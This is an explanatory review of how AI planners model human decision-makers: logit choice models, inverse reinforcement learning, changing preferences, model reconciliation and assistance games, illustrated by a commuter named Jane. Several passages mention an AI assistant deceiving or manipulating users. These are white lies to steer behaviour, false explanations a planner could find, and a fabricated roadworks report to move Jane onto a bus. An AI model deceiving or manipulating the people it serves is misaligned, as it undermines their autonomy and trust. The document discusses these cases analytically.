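# Modelling human decision-makers in AI planning: fixed-objective games, changing preferences and travel choice

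## People inside an AI's plan, and the objection to fixed objectives

Many AI systems have to act around people. A delivery robot shares a pavement with them, a navigation app suggests their route, and a tutoring program picks their next exercise. Each of these is a planner, a system that chooses actions or recommendations to reach a goal. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how people respond, so it needs a human model, a component that predicts what a person will do and sometimes why. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such models broadly, as functions that take in some part of the observed history of an interaction and return a prediction about the other party, such as their next action or current goal.

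*Acceptable Planning* (Mohan, Rakha and Klenk, 2019) gives the example of Jane, who drives to her office every weekday morning. Fifteen minutes before she leaves, an assistant on her phone suggests that she walk to the bus stop and take the direct bus instead. The assistant's goal is to reduce the energy used by travel in the city, while Jane's is to get to work. To be useful, the assistant has to predict her mode choice (car, bus, train, cycle or foot), and it would help to know why she drives.

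That prediction usually starts from an objective function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Economists call the score utility and machine learning researchers call it reward. Jane's function might subtract a point for each minute of travel, subtract points for fuel or fares, and add points for a seat where she can read. If she always picks the option with the highest score, anyone who knows the function and the options can predict her choice.

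Researchers mostly model a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. For Jane, the state might include the time of day, the weather and where her car is. R does not depend on the date, so the same trip in the same conditions earns the same reward on her first morning in the job and on her five-hundredth.

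A game, in the technical sense, has two or more decision-makers, and each one's score depends on what all of them do. The players can be opponents whose scores conflict, as in chess, or teammates whose scores coincide, as when two friends carry a sofa downstairs.

### The 2019 objection

Mohan and colleagues wrote that research on human models comes largely from work on games, which treats people "either as collaborators or opponents with fixed objective functions". They argued that such models are "not sufficient for representing the causation of dynamic and evolving human behavior", such as mode choice, and therefore "cannot be applied to influence it".

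The last step matters most to an assistant like Jane's. The assistant can easily predict that she will drive tomorrow, because she always does, but it needs some idea of why she drives to get her onto the bus. Mohan and colleagues grant that the game models are useful in some settings. A planner can prepare for the worst case when it faces an adversary whose reasons are unknown, and it can assume that a partner on a shared job sees the job as it does. Jane is neither an adversary nor that kind of partner, because she and the assistant have different tasks and aren't competing.

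Still, "cannot" is too strong. If the price of parking rises, a model that assumes drivers have a fixed dislike of spending money will predict that some of them switch. The remedy in *Acceptable Planning* itself draws on economic choice theory, which scores Jane's options with a utility function that does not change over time. The theory adds causes of her choice, such as travel time, cost and household income. The objection therefore treats two separate complaints as one: that game models leave out the causes of everyday choices, and that they hold the person's objective fixed.

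The complaint is part of a wider programme called human-aware AI. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019), the written version of Kambhampati's presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that AI's best-known successes had either worked far from people, like the Mars rovers, or competed against them, like the chess computer Deep Blue. Kambhampati wanted systems that could work alongside people. To do that, a machine needs a model of its own task, an estimate of the person's goals and capabilities, and an estimate of what the person thinks the machine's goals and capabilities are.

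Kambhampati's example is a search-and-rescue robot that finds the shortest path blocked by debris. The human commander has the old map and expects the robot to take that path. The robot can clear the debris and behave as expected, or it can take another path and report the blockage. Human-aware planning therefore already had room for machines that change people, but the report changes only what the commander believes about the route, not the goal of finding the injured. Kambhampati also saw that an assistant with a good model of its user could tell white lies to make the user eat healthily.

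*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) describes the original framework as too narrow for the research it was meant to organise and adds further models, including one for what the machine computes the person's objective *should* be. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the two estimates at the centre of its design. Mohan and colleagues borrowed from behavioural economics and proposed measuring success differently, by how likely a person is to change behaviour after a recommendation.

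### What the survey of the field supports

Mohan and colleagues cite Albrecht and Stone's survey for their claim that existing human models are very limited. The survey supports the related point that many methods still assume the modelled agent's behaviour will not change during the interaction. Albrecht and Stone add that this assumption fails easily when the agent is a person, and they list changing behaviour among nine open problems. In their tables, one of fourteen papers on modelling groups of agents allowed for changing behaviour, as did seven of seventeen papers on assorted other methods. The assumption was therefore far from universal, and they note that newer methods allow more adaptation than early ones, for instance by giving recent observations more weight.

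The survey also mostly supports this history. Early work on modelling others grew out of game theory and chess, which is why many researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when there is no opponent. But it also grew out of dialogue systems that tried to infer what a speaker was planning, so Mohan and colleagues need the qualifier "largely".

Albrecht and Stone write about fixed *behaviour*, but the objection is about fixed *objectives*. A chess player can change her behaviour to suit an opponent's habits while her objective stays the same. A model that only counts Jane's past trips has no objective function, yet its predictions go wrong when she switches to the bus. The survey therefore shows that many models handle change badly, but not that changing objectives are the kind of change they most need to handle.

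Fixed preferences remain a common assumption in 2026. *AWARE-US* (2026), a framework for AI agents that must work out which of a user's requirements to relax when nothing meets them all, lists its assumption of largely static preferences as a limitation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that a user's goals can shift a good deal over months, and that most methods for training and evaluating language models don't account for this.

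### Four things "evolving behaviour" can mean

Suppose Jane drives for ten weeks and starts taking the bus in the eleventh. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) provides notation for what might have changed: a preference state θ, a belief state b and the machine's action a, each with a time index. We should add the procedure Jane uses to get from preferences and beliefs to a choice, since people don't always carry it out well.

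Suppose the drive takes 35 minutes and the bus 38. Jane subtracts one point for each minute of travel and adds some number of points for being able to read on the bus.

She may have been making a mistake. Suppose reading was always worth 6 points to her and she always knew the timetable. Then the bus scored −32 against the car's −35, so by her own objective it was the better choice for all ten weeks. Her objective stayed the same throughout, but she drove out of habit until she stopped to think in the eleventh week.

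Alternatively, her beliefs may have changed. She may have thought the bus took 50 minutes, which gave it a value of −44, and then seen the real time, which raised the value to −32. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may lose that preference if she stops believing it. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of such changes, in which the person's evaluation of every fully described possible world stays constant and her ranking of options changes only because the probabilities do.

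A third possibility is that Jane's tastes changed. She knew the bus took 38 minutes, but reading on it was worth nothing to her, so she valued the bus at −38. Then the car spent some days at the garage, she got used to the ride, and the value of reading rose to 6. Some authors hold that underlying preferences only seem to change. They could say that Jane always liked a quiet half-hour with a book and merely learned how to get one on a bus. Such explanations are hard to refute because one can nearly always posit another skill. The encyclopedia's case that preferences do change includes successful explanations of behaviour that rely on habit formation, the link between bodily changes and what people prefer, and most people's experience of their own lives. I find nothing odd in a child tiring of favourite games, and neither would most readers.

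It can also be hard to tell a change in belief from a change in taste. The economics paper *Preference Discovery* distinguishes learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. If Jane finds out in the eleventh week that she enjoys reading on the bus, her taste may have changed, or she may have learned something that was always true of her.

Finally, the assistant may have caused the change. This possibility can overlap with the others, because it concerns the source of the change. A message might have prompted Jane to break a routine or corrected her idea of the timetable. It might also have made her feel guilty about her emissions, so that driving fell from −35 to −40 and even a bus at −38 now looked better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes this influence in the MDP by letting the machine's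 action affect the person's next θ as well as the next state of the world. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a modest example, in which the timing of an AI adviser's advice affects how engaged the user stays. The best policy withholds advice on familiar tasks to preserve that engagement. Never advising does worst, because the user then gets no help with the hard tasks.

Which explanation is true makes a practical difference. A reminder helps someone who is making a mistake, a timetable helps someone with a false belief, and a free week of bus tickets might change someone's taste. If the messages caused the change, the effect may fade when they stop.

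### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

In every version, the assistant logs fifty drives and then a bus trip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same ambiguity arises for any behaviour. They model a person as a pair, a reward function R and a decision procedure p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some procedure produces that policy from that reward, because one possible procedure outputs π whatever the reward is. A Jane who always drives could be maximising a love of driving, but she could also hate driving and be perfectly minimising her reward, or be an automaton with no preferences.

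Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd readings, because they are at least as simple as the sensible one. Their result also covers Jane's switch in week eleven, because their setting lets the state include the whole history, which makes the switch part of a single long policy.

This problem is less serious for a travel assistant, which can reasonably assume that Jane doesn't hate what she picks every day, and can also ask her. But that assumption doesn't come from the log, and neither does the assumption that her answer can be taken at face value. Milder assumptions leave some ambiguity. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid world, where a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. A method that allows only for random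 error has a worse problem, because it may conclude that someone dislikes an option she likes if a bias repeatedly keeps her from it.

People's choices can also vary through plain noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six cases twice in each session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Inattention could explain all of those changes, but the researchers also fitted a separate model to each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which noise of a constant size would not produce. Some participants seemed to settle on fewer factors over time, while others seemed merely erratic. The sessions spanned two weeks at most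 and the choices had no consequences, so the percentages are weak evidence about commuting. Travel studies could more readily borrow the method of repeating a question after both short and long intervals.

Even with good data, what counts as a change in reward depends on the learning technique. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would output for that person's current state of mind. They think it strange to count a change of belief as a change of reward. Yet a technique that cannot separate beliefs, hunger or bias from preferences will treat a change in any of them as a change in reward.

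### An unknown objective is not a changing one

Some planners start out unsure of what a person wants and learn as they go, but this doesn't answer the objection to fixed objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the clearest example. In its game, a human and a robot share the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. But θ itself is drawn once, at the start, and the paper defines it as static. This is still a fixed-objective model, meaning that the person's objective function stays the same throughout, even if the planner is unsure what it is.

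Suppose the assistant assumes that Jane's taste never changes. It considers two possibilities, that she is a car-lover who drives on 90% of days or a bus-lover who takes the bus on 90% of days, and starts with even odds. Each drive multiplies the odds in favour of the car-lover by nine, and each bus ride divides them by nine, so after fifty drives the odds are 9⁵⁰ to 1. If Jane's taste then changes and she takes the bus every day, the assistant needs fifty bus rides, or ten working weeks, to get back to even odds. Until then it treats her as a car-lover having an unlikely run of days. If the model instead allows a one-in-a-hundred chance each day that her taste has flipped, two bus rides are enough.

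## The logit rule: from a utility function to a predicted choice

If Jane always picked the option with the highest score, she would make the same choice on any two mornings with the same traffic and fares, and so would every commuter who shared her objective. Real commuters' choices vary more than that. The usual fix is to keep the objective function but use it to predict the probability of each option instead of a single choice. In transport, the standard formula is the logit rule, which makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility.

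### Building the formula

The rule starts with what a researcher can measure. Mohan and colleagues write this part of utility, V, as a weighted sum of the trip's attributes and the traveller's characteristics:

V = γ₁ × time + γ₂ × cost + … + λ₁ × income + λ₂ × cars owned + …

Suppose that for commuters like Jane each minute of travel lowers V by 0.02 and each dollar lowers it by 0.1. Her drive takes 35 minutes and costs $3, so V for the car is −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.0. The bus takes 38 minutes and costs $2, which gives −0.76 − 0.2 = −0.96. The model also subtracts a constant 0.54 for the average effect of everything about buses that it leaves out, such as the walk to the stop, so V for the bus is −1.5. Dividing the weight on a minute by the weight on a dollar gives the value of her time, which is 0.02 / 0.1 = $0.20 a minute, or $12 an hour.

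A traveller's income cancels out of the logit rule if it has the same weight for every mode. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a coursebook chapter on mode choice, shows that only the differences between utilities matter, since adding one point to every mode leaves the probabilities unchanged. Jane's income is the same whether she drives or takes the bus, so with a single weight it adds the same amount to both utilities. The equation in *Acceptable Planning* has a single weight, so, read literally, it gives personal traits no effect on the choice. Letting the weight differ between modes solves this. In one of TFResource's examples, transit's utility falls by 0.0087 points for every thousand dollars of household income, so richer travellers are less likely to take it.

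Jane also has reasons that no survey records. She may have a parcel to collect or have slept badly. The model therefore adds a random error ε to V for each mode, so that U = V + ε. Jane knows both V and ε and picks the mode with the larger U. The researcher knows only V, so Jane's choice looks partly random to the researcher.

The logit rule assumes that every ε comes from a Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−e^(−με)), a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. It also assumes that the errors are independent and have the same spread for every mode and every person. Their variance is π²/(6μ²), so a larger μ means less noise. Modellers use this distribution largely for convenience. According to TFResource, it looks much like the normal distribution but gives a closed-form formula, which normal errors do not.

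The derivation by Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, needs two facts about Gumbel variables. The first is that the difference between two independent ones with the same μ follows a logistic distribution. Jane drives when the bus's error exceeds the car's by less than V(car) − V(bus), and the logistic distribution gives the probability of that directly:

P(car) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ[V(car) − V(bus)]))

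The second fact deals with longer menus. The largest of several Gumbel utilities is itself a Gumbel variable, centred on (1/μ) ln Σ e^(μV), a quantity called the log-sum. One can therefore compare the car with "the best of the rest" as if there were only two options, and the algebra gives the general rule:

P(i) = e^(μV(i)) / Σⱼ e^(μV(j))

With μ = 1, Jane's car gets e^(−1.0) = 0.368 and her bus gets e^(−1.5) = 0.223. The chance that she drives is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.223), or 62%.

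The probability of choosing an option rises with its utility along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%. Cutting ten minutes from Jane's bus ride raises its utility by 0.2 and lowers her chance of driving from 62% to 57%. For a commuter whose chance of driving starts at 98%, the same cut lowers it by less than half a percentage point. The model therefore predicts that most of the choices a travel assistant changes will be those of people who were already wavering.

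Researchers estimate the weights from data, usually by maximum likelihood. They start with a set of weights, compute the probability that the rule gives to each choice people made, add up the logarithms of those probabilities, and adjust the weights until the total is as high as possible. For example, if 100 commuters face the same choice and 62 drive, the total is 62 ln p + 38 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of driving. The total peaks at p = 0.62, which implies a utility gap of ln(62/38) = 0.49 between driving and the alternative. To estimate separate weights for time and cost, researchers need data on people whose travel times and costs differ.

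Jane's own travel log can't give a usable estimate of her preference for the car. With fifty drives and no bus rides, the log-likelihood keeps rising as the utility gap between car and bus grows, so the best estimate of that gap is infinite. Modellers avoid this problem by pooling data from many travellers, which requires assuming that Jane resembles them.

### The same formula in game theory and AI

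Outside transport, the logit rule is the usual form of quantal response, a game theory model of players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. Security researchers use it to predict where an attacker will strike. AI researchers call a person who follows the rule Boltzmann-rational.

For a sequence of choices, Q(s, a) replaces utility. It is the immediate reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. Economists have long fitted such models to people's decisions, and a parallel field in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields reached the same rule, in which choice probabilities are proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/σ), where σ is 1/μ.

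Economists and machine learning researchers disagree about what the noise is. In the economists' version, people always take their best option, and the randomness reflects what the researcher can't see. In the machine learning version, the person's reward includes a bonus for entropy, or spreading choices across actions, as if people liked being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust don't see why anyone would care about that. They mention another derivation, in which entropy represents the effort of gathering information about the options. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (Hawkins and Armantalab, 2026) discusses another, in which choices vary because people pursue goals they can't all meet at once, such as taking the best option and having some variety.

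The difference matters for a travel assistant because a reminder helps Jane if she is choosing carelessly, but not if she has good reasons that the model leaves out.

### From single choices to whole routes

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the logit rule to a driver's whole route across a city, which involves dozens of linked choices. They described each route by 22 counts, f, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is the sum of these counts weighted by θ, written θ·f. The probability of a route is e^(θ·f) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all the routes considered.

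The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues justified this formula. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average counts, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference between routes beyond what the counts require. The learning procedure therefore adjusts the weights until the predicted counts match the real ones. For example, if the real drivers cover more interstate miles than the model predicts, the procedure raises the weight on interstate miles.

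The data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest, and tested it on 7,403 trips, giving it the start and destination of each. The model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the drivers drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model.

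They also tested a model that applies the logit rule turn by turn, scoring each turn by the best route that follows it. It reached 77.3%, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only a little from treating routes as wholes. The two models differ when routes branch unevenly. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the route model gives each a third. A turn-by-turn model can reproduce the equal split if it scores each road by the log-sum of all the routes that continue from it. Transport researchers use such a model, called recursive logit.

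In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the group used the taxi data to predict a driver's destination from the first part of the trip. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the method at a much larger scale and reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, that model has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips. Solving the full probabilistic model on a worldwide road network takes a lot of computation, so the method combines it with faster deterministic route-finding, and an adjustable planning horizon sets the balance between the two.

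### The BART forecast

The rule's most famous test was a railway. In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, BART, was under construction around San Francisco, and the official forecast had it carrying about 15% of work trips. The economist Daniel McFadden, who had worked out the logit model for travel, saw a chance to test whether it could predict demand for a mode that didn't exist yet. His team surveyed commuters before the opening and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, gives the results for journeys to work:

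| Mode | Actual share | Forecast share | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The BART forecast was remarkably close, off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes the model look more accurate than it was. The forecast for driving alone was four percentage points too low, and the bus forecast was more than a fifth too high. McFadden wrote that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much it mattered to reach BART by car or bus. The BART forecast was still far better than the official one, and it came from a model with fixed weights.

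This shows that a fixed objective can represent changing travel behaviour. Commuters changed how they got to work because their options changed, and the model predicted the change. Forecasting the effect of something new is the main reason economists estimate preferences instead of extrapolating from past behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been high for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a cut would do. A model of Danish car owners' preferences predicted that cutting the new-car tax and raising the petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce emissions. Unlike with the BART forecast, there is no outcome to check this prediction against.

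Random utility, the idea that people maximise U = V + ε, still dominates travel research. Hawkins and Armantalab point out that even the machine learning versions usually keep it and only make V more flexible. *Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using a language model first to search for a utility formula for each demographic group and then to describe each individual's preferences. On Swiss travel choices and vaccine decisions, the method scored at least 6.5% higher than the best competing method on F1, a measure of how well predicted choices match real ones. Removing either stage lowered the score by at least 18%, so the utility formula still contributed substantially to the method's accuracy.

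Hawkins and Armantalab think researchers in their field can predict single choices fairly well but have a comparatively poor understanding of how behaviour changes.

### Red buses and blue buses

The logit rule is known to give absurd predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a second company starts running buses on Jane's route, identical to the first company's except that they are blue instead of red. The choice of colour should not lead anyone to give up driving. But under the rule, the ratio of any two probabilities depends only on those two options, so the ratio of the car's probability to each bus's must stay at 0.368 to 0.223. The car's share therefore falls from 62% to 45%, and the two buses get 27% each.

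Modellers call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also makes the rule useful for forecasting, since one can add a new mode without refitting everything else. The problem is the assumption that errors are independent. If Jane dislikes buses for a reason the model leaves out, she dislikes both of them, but the model treats the blue bus's error as unrelated to the other's.

A nested logit puts similar options in a group. Jane first chooses between car and bus, and then between colours. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, the second bus adds k ln 2 to the utility of the bus group, where k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how distinct the two buses are. At k = 1 the model is the same as the plain logit, and the probability that Jane takes the car is 45%. At k = 0.2 it is 59%, and as k approaches zero it approaches 62%, the same as with one bus. The modeller estimates k from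 data. In Bierlaire's example of 2,544 choices between flights, grouping the two kinds of one-stop itinerary improved the fit so much that a standard test decisively rejected the plain logit, with a statistic of 35.4 against a threshold of 3.84.

A mixed logit lets tastes differ between people by averaging the logit formula over a distribution of weights. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models* notes that this can break the independence property. For example, if two-thirds of commuters are car-lovers who drive 95% of the time and the rest are bus-lovers who drive 5% of the time, 65% of trips are by car. Adding the blue bus lowers that share only to 61%, because most of the blue bus's passengers switch from the red one. A plain logit fitted to the same 65% would predict a fall to 48%.

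The red bus/blue bus problem also casts some doubt on the route model's equal split. Ziebart and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model gives three equally good routes a probability of one third each. But if two of those routes differ only in the last block, they are near-duplicates, like the two buses, and it is more sensible to give them 25% each and the third route 50%.

Neither repair lets a person's objective change. In a mixed logit, tastes vary across the population, but each commuter's tastes stay fixed. In their basic forms, both repairs also leave out state dependence, the effect of Monday's choice on Tuesday's.

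### Noise or weak preference?

Jane's 62% is also ambiguous in a way that grouping the buses doesn't resolve. In the formula, μ appears only as a multiplier of V, so a utility gap of 0.5 with μ = 1 gives exactly the same probability as a gap of 5 with μ = 0.1. In the first case Jane hardly cares how she travels, while in the second she strongly prefers the car but chooses erratically. Data on her choices can't distinguish the two cases, so modellers fix μ at 1 and express utilities in units of noise.

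Weights from different models should be put on the same scale before they are compared. In Bierlaire's flight example, the weight on each $100 of fare is −1.81 in the plain logit and −2.81 in one version of the nested model, but the nested figure becomes −1.54 on the same scale as the plain logit. Ratios of weights can be compared directly because μ cancels, so "Jane would pay 20 cents to save a minute" is a safer statement than "Jane cares a lot about time".

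Asking people the same question twice, as Keswani and colleagues did with their kidney cases, can distinguish a lasting hidden reason, which produces the same answer each time, from momentary noise. But it doesn't show whether a person is indifferent or erratic, because someone who chooses the car with probability 0.62 will contradict herself on 47% of repeats in either case.

### What behaviour cannot identify

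The logit rule assumes that Jane prefers the options she chooses more often. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without some assumption linking choices to preferences, any reward function fits any behaviour. They distinguish this problem from two milder ambiguities. First, doubling every reward or adding a constant is harmless because the best behaviour stays the same. Second, several reward functions may fit because the person has faced too few situations, and observing her in more of them can resolve this. If she may be irrational in unknown ways, observing her in more situations may not help.

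An assistant that knows Jane's behaviour perfectly but assumes nothing about her rationality may still serve her badly. Whatever it does on her behalf, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour. To do better, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. The logit rule is one such assumption. It treats people's deviations from their best option as random, and everything inferred about their preferences using the rule depends on this.

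*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world. As with rewards, an observer can infer this model only partly from behaviour, so after circumstances change, they may be able to predict only a set of possible actions rather than a single one.

### When the human model is wrong

People's errors aren't purely random, so the practical question is how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does. Jane's bus constant of −0.54 shows how this can happen. Suppose she believes the bus takes 50 minutes, 12 more than it really does. That belief lowers the bus's utility by 0.24 points, and a model that uses the true timetable will attribute the drop to a dislike of buses. Its prediction for tomorrow will still be right, so the error won't show until someone tries to influence her. If the assistant shows her the timetable,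 the model will predict no change, because the true travel time is the same. But her chance of driving will drop from 62% to 56%.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of mistake in simulations. In one, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps she plans ahead. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one. Across the tests, using the wrong model of the person impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. A learner with the correct model of a person's bias could learn more from some biased people than from rational ones.

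Some departures from the assumed choice model are harmless and others of similar size are not, so two mathematical results that seem contradictory can both be true. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds, in the sense that the inferred reward still leads to the right behaviour. In a one-off choice, for example, a wrong noise level stretches or shrinks Jane's utilities but keeps them in order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

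Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, help to identify which errors in the human model are dangerous. They first proved that, in the worst case, when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have true reward parameters very far from the inferred ones. The example is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set. They then added a smoothness condition, roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the human model, so a better model guarantees a tighter bound. Experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a moon-landing game were consistent with this more optimistic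 result.

The guarantee is good news for anyone improving human models, but it covers the reward's parameters, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments amplify small errors in them. This can be a problem for assistants designed to change behaviour, because a planner that alters Jane's options or information deliberately puts her in a new environment.

Later work has mostly tried to make the human model more accurate. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers the memory limits from what people do. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, so it can't model Jane with a false timetable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the fitting much simpler, but acknowledges that if people don't follow the assumed rule, the reward it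 recovers may not be their real one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, which it finds in earlier attempts to allow for human error, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. It infers rewards from someone who is still learning how to act, like a commuter in her first weeks on a new route.

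## People as teammates with a shared goal

If a machine and a person share a goal, the machine can skip much of the inference described so far, because either the goal is already known or the machine's only task is to help the person reach hers. Most research on human-AI teams assumes a shared goal in some form. This assumption suits two friends carrying a sofa, but it less obviously suits Jane, who wants to get to work, and an assistant meant to cut the city's fuel use.

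### Correcting what a teammate believes

Kambhampati points out that the search-and-rescue robot and its commander may well start with the same model of the task. If they do, the robot can use its own model as a first guess at the commander's. That guess goes out of date once the robot finds the debris, and the robot has to explain what has changed.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this process model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticised earlier systems for explaining plans purely in terms of the machine's own model, which they called a "soliloquy". *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that make the machine's best plan the best plan in that model too. The planner searches for the smallest such set.

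Suppose the assistant and Jane both want only to get her to work quickly. Jane thinks the drive takes 35 minutes and the bus 50. The assistant knows that the bus takes 38 minutes, that roadworks have lengthened the drive to 45, and that the bus has new seats. If it tells her only the bus time, she will still think the car is faster, at 35 minutes to 38. The same happens if it mentions only the roadworks, at 45 to 50. She needs both facts to see that the bus is faster, but she doesn't need to know about the seats. Sometimes several explanations are equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people can value one more than another even when they are equivalent in theory.

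The two sides could in principle reconcile their goals as well. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) says that preferences could count as part of the model. But the usual procedure only makes the person's picture of the machine more accurate. If the assistant's real aim is to save fuel, it can tell Jane so, and she will understand exactly why it recommends the bus but still have no reason to take it. The commander shares the machine's goal of finding the injured, so for him understanding a good plan is almost the same as agreeing with it.

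Giving Jane facts about her trip is more promising, but it requires knowing what she already believes. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* surveys systems that try to correct a person's understanding of a task, and reports that they assume the machine's picture of that understanding is accurate. An assistant that relies on this assumption could mistake Jane's dislike of buses for ignorance of the timetable and explain what she already knows.

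A planner that reasons about beliefs could also exploit them. The standard algorithm offers only true changes to a person's beliefs, but Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that without this restriction it could find shorter, false explanations. They asked 147 people about such behaviour in an imagined rescue team. Opinions split into two camps, but people were more tolerant of deceiving a machine, and about 60% approved of a white lie told to a robot teammate. An assistant with its own agenda has more opportunity to deceive than a rescue robot does, since a false report of roadworks would get Jane onto the bus as effectively as a true one.

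### A shared goal that only the person knows

An assistance game drops the assumption that the machine knows the goal, but still assumes that the goal is shared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple:

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of each next state. Θ contains the possible values of the reward parameter θ. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ, which never changes.

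In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples, and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she worked alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if she does that here, a robot that interprets her action as solo work learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, and the total comes to 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the total is 51, about four points higher.

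Her actions can therefore reveal θ in two ways. She tends to do what she likes, and she may choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot weren't there is not, in general, the human's best policy.

How much the robot learns depends on which of these it thinks she is doing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot adding blocks to a two-block tower. There are two possible designs: A, where the next block has to go beside the tower, and B, where it can go beside the tower or on top. A robot that assumes the person is just building efficiently expects an A-builder to place the block beside the tower every time and a B-builder to do so half the time. Seeing her place it there therefore doubles the odds of A. If the robot began more than two-thirds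 sure of B, it will still think B more likely after that, so it will complete B whatever she does.

Their remedy is a robot that expects her to consider how it will react. A person who wants B would then put the block on top, because that can't be mistaken for A. A block beside the tower therefore becomes strong evidence for A. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this lets the robot identify the goal in one step.

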